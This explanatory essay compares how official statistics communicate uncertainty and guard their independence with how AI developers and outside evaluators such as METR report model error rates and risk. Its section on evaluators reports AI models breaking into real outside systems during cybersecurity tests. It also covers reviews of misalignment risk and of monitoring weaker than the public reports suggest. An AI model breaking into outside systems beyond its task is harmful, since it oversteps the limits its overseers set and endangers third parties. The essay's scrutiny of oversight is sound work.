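In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.5 with the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

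Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Pooling their four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found these effects, compared with showing the figure alone:

| Outcome | Range (d) | Verbal statement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
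| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the range lowered trust in the number by about 0.2 points out of 7, and the verbal statement lowered it by about 0.7. A range shows readers roughly how wrong the figure might be, while the verbal statement leaves them to guess.

The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019, in a live article about the British labour market. Readers saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9 per cent, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 per cent. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. These volunteers already thought well of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness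 at 5.3 out of 7, so the result may not hold for people who are more suspicious of official figures.

Readers seem to notice that a range exists more than how wide it is. In another of the experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, and neither change significantly altered how uncertain people thought the figure was. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect on its own. This is a problem for AI scores, where the correct margin can be twice the usual one, because a reader might take "85 per cent, plus or minus 3" and "85 per cent, plus or minus 6" in much the same way. The BLS avoids this problem by writing that a rate "changed little", which states what the width implies.

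Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly reduced trust in the people who had produced the number, by 0.12 points.

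A further study of 2,309 people in Britain used figures for daily deaths. The verbal statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number, and the range did not. But the range also did not make the number seem more uncertain, even when the number was a forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths. Ranges may therefore have preserved trust in these experiments partly because some readers ignored them.

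*Informed decisions about public health and social measures* makes a stronger claim, that openness about how certain the evidence is may increase trust. Neither van der Bles and colleagues nor Kerr and colleagues found any format that increased trust, although Kerr's group cites earlier studies of earthquake and climate projections in which some formats did. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that a producer that prints a range loses little trust but should not expect to gain any.

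### Choosing a format

Whether readers understand a range is a separate question from whether they resent it. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested this with British GDP in research funded by the ONS. They surveyed 3,045 adults in November 2018, when the ONS estimated annual growth at 1.5 per cent, and 4,201 in August 2020, when it estimated a fall of 21.7 per cent. Each person saw the ONS's headline figure in one of several forms:

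- the headline alone
- the headline with the word "about"
- a warning that the estimate was likely to change as new information arrived
- the warning and a 60 per cent interval, which in 2018 ran from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent
- the warning and a *density strip*, a horizontal bar that is darkest around the estimate and fades in steps to mark the 30, 60 and 90 per cent intervals
- the warning and a bell curve with the same shading

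The bell curve resembles a single slice through one of the Bank of England's fan charts, in which shaded bands follow growth over time. The researchers calculated the intervals from past revisions, so the intervals showed only the uncertainty that can be measured from revisions.

People in the control group, who saw only the headline, did not take it as exact. In 2018 they put the chance that growth had been exactly 1.5 per cent at about 50 per cent, on average. Galvão and Mitchell read this as evidence that the public expects uncertainty. It also shows how much people underestimate that uncertainty, since by the researchers' own measure of past revisions, the chance that the final figure would round to 1.5 was only about 5 per cent.

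The survey then asked for the chance that growth had been between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent, or within the same distance of the estimate in 2020. People chose from seven answers, and the right one was 30 per cent. In 2020 they also spread 100 percentage points over seven possible ranges of growth. The researchers scored this as:

distance = sum of (person's probability − correct probability)²

A perfect answer scores zero. The results were approximately:

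| Format | Right answer, 2018 | Right answer, 2020 | Median distance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline alone | 10% | 10% | 0.11 |
| "About" | 9% | 12% | 0.11 |
| Warning of revision | 10% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Interval | 14% | 17% | 0.09 |
| Density strip | 13% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Bell curve | 13% | 17% | 0.09 |

Formats with numbers generally did better than words, but understanding stayed low. Random guessing would give the right answer about 14 per cent of the time, and even the best formats barely beat that. No format was clearly best, since the density strip ranked first on distance but below the interval and the bell curve on the 2020 question.

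The numbers were more useful for correcting people's overestimates of the uncertainty. In 2020 the control group's range of plausible values was 12 percentage points wide on average, compared with about 2.6 for a 90 per cent interval based on past revisions. Showing people either the interval or the density strip narrowed their ranges by about 3.5 points.

The benefits went mainly to people who had heard of the ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. For everyone else, the numerical formats had little or no effect on the distance score, and the verbal warnings worsened it. If the same holds for AI, a margin of error beside a test score will help engineers and professional buyers more than casual users.

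Galvão and Mitchell concluded that none of the formats harmed trust in the ONS, but they measured trust indirectly. They asked people why the ONS revises GDP and counted how many blamed mistakes or vested interests. No format changed those shares significantly. About a quarter of the control group blamed vested interests, so some distrust existed whatever the format.

### Doubt about the evidence behind a number

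A range describes how far a number may be from the truth, given the evidence, but the evidence itself may be poor. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, calls the first kind *direct uncertainty* and the second *indirect uncertainty*, which producers usually express through caveats or quality grades. If an AI model scores 85 per cent with a margin of 3 points, the margin is direct uncertainty, and the possibility that the model saw the questions in training is indirect.

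In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested evidence-quality labels on 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection with COVID-19. Those who read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than those who saw no label (d = 0.25) and thought eye protection less effective. Reading that the quality was high made no significant difference, so people who saw no label had responded as if the evidence were good.

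Leaving out a warning about weak evidence misleads readers in a way that leaving out a margin of error may not. Galvão and Mitchell's control group expected some error in GDP without being told about it, but Schneider's participants did not seem to suspect weak evidence until someone pointed it out. Readers probably also assume a score is sound when a developer publishes it without mentioning possible contamination. A fall in trust after an honest label is no reason to drop the label, because weak evidence ought to persuade people less.

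The effect of the "low" label was larger than the pooled effect of a range but smaller than the effect of a vague verbal statement. These figures come from different topics and countries, so they do not prove that readers react more strongly to one kind of doubt than to another.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, varied how a text presented both kinds of uncertainty. The text described a trial of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. They analysed answers from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway. Some versions stated in plain language how certain the evidence was, some used the standard wording of GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, and some did not mention the certainty of the evidence.

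In the United States, 37 per cent of readers understood how uncertain the benefit was after reading the plain version, 33 per cent after reading the GRADE version and 21 per cent after reading neither. In Norway the shares were 53, 42 and 42 per cent. Each group had only 70 to 100 people, so the Norwegian difference could be due to chance. The margin of error was harder to grasp. Between 21 and 36 per cent of those who saw one understood what it implied, compared with 4 per cent or fewer of those who did not see one.

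Producers of statistics have to decide which uncertainties to state first. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit advises against presenting a range as final when it leaves out large uncertainties, and recommends putting two or three important caveats at the top instead of a long list. If an AI score comes from a single judge model, its dependence on that judge may deserve more prominence than a narrow margin of error that doesn't account for that dependence.

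### Warnings, confidence and accuracy rates in AI systems

Studies of AI users often measure behaviour instead of opinions. Researchers give people a system's answers, some of them wrong, and count how often people accept them. Accepting a wrong answer is called *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is called *underreliance*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as less studied but potentially just as harmful.

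General warnings seem to achieve little. Kıyak and colleagues tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students using the chatbot for diagnostic reasoning and reported that the warning failed. Their trial is among the studies compared in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026).

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position and boldness of disclaimers on short texts about medicine, finance and AI. Neither significantly changed how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. But people rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.2 to 3.4 when there was one, so the question was probably a poor measure. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more believable. The survey suggests that some users take a warning as a sign of honesty, but it cannot show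 how common this is because it had only 52 participants, most of them highly educated.

Doubt works better when it is stated within the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. *The Decision to Verify* notes that people with access to the AI checked facts less than those without it.

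Other features of an answer can also raise or lower reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by giving 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers attributed to an invented model. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can therefore act as an expression of confidence even when the answer includes no statement of certainty.

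In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a prediction model had been on test data and then let them see how it performed. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they observed.

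Chatbot users often cannot tell whether an answer is accurate. A programmer finds out quickly when code does not run, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may never learn that the answer was wrong. Even people assigned to assess answers can miss errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and other surface features, and missed errors in well-written answers.

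### One figure or a thousand answers

Someone reading a GDP release judges one number and usually does nothing about it, whereas a chatbot user judges many answers, may act on each, and probably never opens a system card. The experiments reflect this difference, since those on official statistics mostly asked people how much they trusted a figure, while those on chatbots mostly measured whether people accepted a wrong answer. A range that doesn't harm trust in a statistic could still fail to reduce overreliance on a chatbot.

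A chatbot user cannot use an overall error rate to decide which answers to check, even if the rate is accurate and well presented. Suppose a model gets 8 answers in 100 wrong and the user has time to check 10. Ten answers chosen at random would contain, on average, 0.8 errors. If the model expressed doubt about 10 answers that included 4 of the 8 errors, checking those would catch five times as many. If it expressed doubt at random, its warnings would be no better than a general notice. Warnings about particular answers are more like the reliability flag on a single table cell in official statistics than the margin of error around a national total.

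The findings about statistics apply best to people such as buyers comparing models, journalists and regulators, who see a published AI score and judge it once, as readers do with GDP figures. For them, a range beside the score is likely to damage trust less than a sentence about "some uncertainty", and it should come with an explanation of what its width means. The finding that people assume the evidence is good unless told otherwise probably applies to them too.

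A company is less sure than a statistical office to keep its readers' trust when it states uncertainty. The experiments attributed their figures to official reports, civil servants or unnamed experts. Readers may see a range from a company selling the product as unusually candid, or as an excuse prepared in advance, but the experiments tested neither reaction.

These studies also leave open how people respond to repeated statements of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues measured responses to one article, and Todkar's participants read around ten texts. A regular chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times and could learn to ignore it. The same could happen with expressions of doubt, especially if a model attaches them to answers that turn out to be right. The effect Kim and colleagues found might therefore weaken over months of use.

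Developers can test how users respond by showing randomly chosen groups different statements of uncertainty, as the BBC did. If 30 per cent of users normally check an answer that is wrong, a developer would need about 1,400 wrong answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. A popular chatbot would collect that many quickly. Planting errors in answers to real medical questions would be wrong, but the developer could have people judge a sample of ordinary answers afterwards and compare how each group had treated the wrong ones. It should also count how often users rejected right answers, because a warning that made people doubt everything would appear to work if the developer looked only at wrong answers.

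## Independence of the producer

When a producer reports an error in its own work, readers can usually trust that the error exists, because few companies would invent faults in their own products. Many readers will also infer that the producer found nothing worse, which is a safe conclusion only if the producer could not have hidden a worse error.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had been off for 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Readers have little reason to doubt such an embarrassing admission, but they cannot tell from it whether Anthropic also found something worse and left it out.

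Suppose that 50 of every 100 models have a serious flaw, and that developers find it in 40 of them through their own tests. If developers report everything they find, the other 60 models get clean reports, and 10 of those 60 (17 per cent) have an undetected flaw. If developers hide half of the serious flaws they find, 80 models get clean reports and 30 of them (38 per cent) are flawed. If they hide every flaw, all 100 models get clean reports and readers learn nothing. A clean report looks the same in all three cases, so readers need to know how easily a developer could have hidden a flaw.

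### How official statistics make hiding harder

Statistical offices could hide errors too, and governments often have reason to want this. The UK Statistics Authority's code of practice therefore restricts what producers and ministers can do with a figure before publication.

Producers must list their releases in a calendar covering the next 12 months and, where possible, give an exact date and time four weeks ahead. The standard time is 9.30 on a weekday morning. Producers therefore commit to a date before they know the figure. A minister who wanted to delay bad unemployment figures until after an election would need the chief statistician to agree and to explain the delay publicly.

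Before release, only people who produce or check the figures, or need them for operations, may see them, and the producer keeps a list of these people. Others with early access could trade on the figures, prepare a distracting announcement or press for changes. In June 2018 President Trump, who had been briefed on the American jobs figures the night before, tweeted an hour before publication that he was looking forward to them, and investors correctly took this as a sign of good news. British law allows ministers to see some finished statistics up to 24 hours early, but the ONS ended this practice for its own figures in 2017.

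When statisticians control the methods, a minister cannot get a better figure by asking for a different calculation. The United Nations' principles require statistical agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. Under the British code, the chief statistician or head of profession for statistics in each body has the final say on methods, content and timing. That person must also approve major revisions and any decision to stop producing a set of statistics, since ending a series can also hide bad news.

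The United Nations' principles also entitle agencies to comment when people misuse their figures. The British code makes this a duty, so a minister who misquotes a figure can expect an objection from the office that produced it or from the regulator.

That regulator is separate from the producers, although its separation from the ONS is incomplete because the 2007 act made the UK Statistics Authority responsible for both. *The Code of Practice 3.0 is now live!*, from the Office for Statistics Regulation, explains that the regulator's director general reports to the chair of the Authority's board and that a committee of non-executive directors oversees its work. No producer attends the committee, which also proposes the regulator's budget. The regulator can remove accreditation, as it did with the Labour Force Survey's figures, and can criticise misuse in public, but it cannot fine anyone.

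### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

In August 2025 the BLS published weak job growth for July and large downward revisions for the two months before. President Trump accused the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the figures, gave no evidence, and dismissed her. The BLS had announced the release date in advance and used its normal methods, but neither protected her. A commissioner's term lasts four years, and the President can end it early.

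*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) describes the year that followed. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. The deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski, ran the BLS until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked there since 2015. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance, along with the research behind it.

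Hours before the vote, the BLS had reported a loss of 23,000 jobs in July and cut its job figures for May and June by a total of 103,000, the largest downward revision since the one that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since the dismissal. An office trying to please the President would probably not have published several months of job losses, though readers could not tell whether the actual losses were larger. Inflated payroll figures would probably lead to a large downward benchmark revision, and the preliminary revision for March 2026 was small. The unemployment rate has no benchmark revision, so it depends more on the independence of the staff.

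The damage to the BLS's capacity is easier to see. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has reduced its sample for consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The dismissal did not cause all of this, since the bureau had been short of money for years under both parties and lost many staff in the wider federal cuts of 2025.

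Some threats to its independence also remain. The administration is moving about 50,000 federal employees into a category with weaker job protection. Erica Groshen, who led the BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani she feared that people who produce statistics would be among them.

The effect on public trust is harder to measure. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) cites a Center for Economic Policy Research estimate that lost confidence may have cut American GDP by roughly $20 billion. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the economy, too little to distinguish from the usual errors in GDP estimates. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved, so it is weak evidence of how much trust was lost. The forum also noted that the preliminary benchmark revision of 2026 attracted little attention. This could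 mean that confidence has recovered, or only that the revision was too small to draw complaints.

One objection to treating statistical offices as a model is that they have stakes too. Governments fund them and benefit from favourable figures, and the Greek case shows how far political pressure can go. Offices also want to look competent, which gives them a reason to play down their mistakes. The ONS email about an industry sample of five people was far more candid than the usual published warning.

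A statistician at the BLS normally earns the same whether employment rises or falls, and the errors a statistician might want to hide are usually unrelated to whether the news is good for the government. The commissioner's dismissal weakened this arrangement at the top, because a commissioner now knows that publishing an unwelcome figure could get them fired, even if the figure is right. Independence therefore depends partly on how governments behave, since the written rules make interference easier to notice but not impossible.

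### The same protections at an AI developer

AI developers have few of these protections:

| Protection | Statistical office | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | The office announces it before knowing the figure | The company chooses it after seeing the results |
| Early access | Mainly people who produce and check the figure | Includes executives who decide whether to sell the model |
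| Methods | The chief statistician decides | The company decides which tests to run and report |
| Misuse | The office must challenge it | The company has no such duty, and may benefit |
| Regulator | It can remove accreditation | No regulator accredits published error rates |

A developer can mislead readers without falsifying a result. Suppose it tests a model on five equally good versions of a 500-question test, and the model's true accuracy on each is 85 per cent. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The usual margin of error does not account for this selection, because it applies to a test chosen in advance.

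For an AI developer, the equivalent of a release calendar would be to publish a list of tests and scoring rules before running them, and then publish every result. The developer could still run tests privately before publishing the list, but an outsider could prevent that by holding the questions.

Developers also set the standards by which they judge their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 assesses the company's models and lists updates to its thresholds for automating AI research and developing novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to update a threshold, but Anthropic is deciding on limits that its own models might cross. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

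Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals and details of its training could help competitors. Statistical offices also withhold information, such as answers that could identify a respondent, but they follow published rules that apply whether or not the results are flattering. Readers of a system card usually cannot tell whether the developer left something out to protect a secret or to hide a weakness.

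### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outside evaluators can narrow this gap if the developer shows them what it withholds from the public. In 2026, METR, the non-profit that publishes time horizons, reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk, under terms that varied.

For an early review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

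The review of 20 October assessed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

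The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known it without the review.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But the reviewers had no evidence beyond the report they were reviewing, and they knew while writing that Anthropic could stop publication.

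Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced much closer access for METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gives up its veto and may demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a cut justified.

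The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR described the company's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the announcement. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

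In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree, but cannot examine much of the evidence to decide who is right.

Evaluators with more access may therefore be less free to publish their evidence. METR's October review relied on one document and had no redactions. Its November assessment used far more evidence, but METR could not publish much of it. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

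Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, considers the independence of AI evaluators a serious problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that outsiders can judge an evaluator only if it publishes its evidence and methods. Otherwise, companies could hire friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Cotra also thinks most of the safety claims companies make are too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence.

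Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

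METR's reviews can still be useful, even though these are good reasons to doubt that it could stop Anthropic from doing something. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. While gathering records for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth case, which nobody had hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

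METR has also criticised the evidence in reviews that accepted the company's overall risk rating. The ratings may have been right, or evaluators may hesitate to reject them outright. METR was willing to publish a miscounted survey answer and a disagreement over a threshold, which counts against the second explanation but does not rule it out.

### Testers who do not need permission

Once a model is on sale, testers can buy access to it without the developer's agreement. Artificial Analysis, for example, chooses its own questions and can publish a hallucination rate that developers would leave off their launch pages. Developers can still prepare their models for well-known tests. Reuel and colleagues also found that for nearly all model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported results, which suggests that independent checks are rare.

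External testing is also limited in what it can rule out. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic.

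Testers can have their own interests, for example if they sell services to AI companies or depend on them for early access. But their interests differ from the developer's, and when several testers test the same model, one that favours the developer risks being contradicted by the others.

### Laws against misleading statements

Laws can discourage developers from hiding limitations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

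SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters because insiders are often the only people who know what a company has left out. Developers may cut trade secrets and security information from their published documents, but they must describe the cuts, give reasons as far as they can, and keep the full text for five years. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any.

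The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers. The act's ban on misleading statements also does not cover most published error rates, because they rarely concern catastrophic risk. A misleading hallucination rate for a chatbot, for example, would usually fall under ordinary consumer law.

Consumer law can lead companies to explain their accuracy claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. By the usual rule for tests without failures, supporting that claim would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe error. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its marketing. A statistical office gives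 much the same information in its definition and methods note.

State laws on AI may not last in their present form. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that it had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. Both the draft bill and the support for SB 53 are consistent with a company that favours regulation and also has an interest in its terms.

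### The auditor's example

Financial reporting shows that a producer with a large stake in its own figures can still publish figures that others use. A company that sells shares prepares its own accounts and benefits if they look good, but American law requires an outside auditor to examine them. The auditor may not own shares in the client. A listed company that replaces its auditor must announce the change, and a separate board inspects the audit firms.

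When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it needed audited accounts but no comparable audit of its models' error rates. Such an audit would require agreed rules for calculating the rates, like those accountants have for profit. Cotra's complaint about vague claims suggests that safety reporting is far from having such rules. Audits can fail even with agreed rules, as Enron's did, partly because the client pays the auditor.

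### Signing up to the statistics code

The UK's voluntary scheme lets AI developers adopt some of these duties without a new law. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we do* describes it as recognising organisations outside official statistics that apply the code's principles. The code encourages members to publish a statement of how they meet the principles, and the regulator keeps a public register of members.

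A developer that joined could promise to announce its tests in advance, explain corrections and publish uncertainty alongside its scores. It would struggle to meet the first principle, which bars producers from withholding or misrepresenting data because of political or commercial influence. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment protected Anthropic from competitors, so on a strict reading they would breach that principle even if they were sensible.

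The scheme also has weaker consequences than the system for official statistics, because only official statistics can receive accreditation, which the regulator can take away. A company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment, although a published commitment would give journalists and customers something specific to hold it to. The regulator's experience is with public statistics, and the largest AI developers are American.

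Independent testers would find the scheme easier to join than developers would, because their reputation depends on the figures and they have fewer trade secrets to protect. METR's dated log of changes and Artificial Analysis's published formulas already satisfy part of the code. A developer could start with one set of figures, such as a monthly failure rate from a random sample of conversations. It could fix the definition and release dates a year ahead, and ask an outside evaluator to confirm that it published every month's result.
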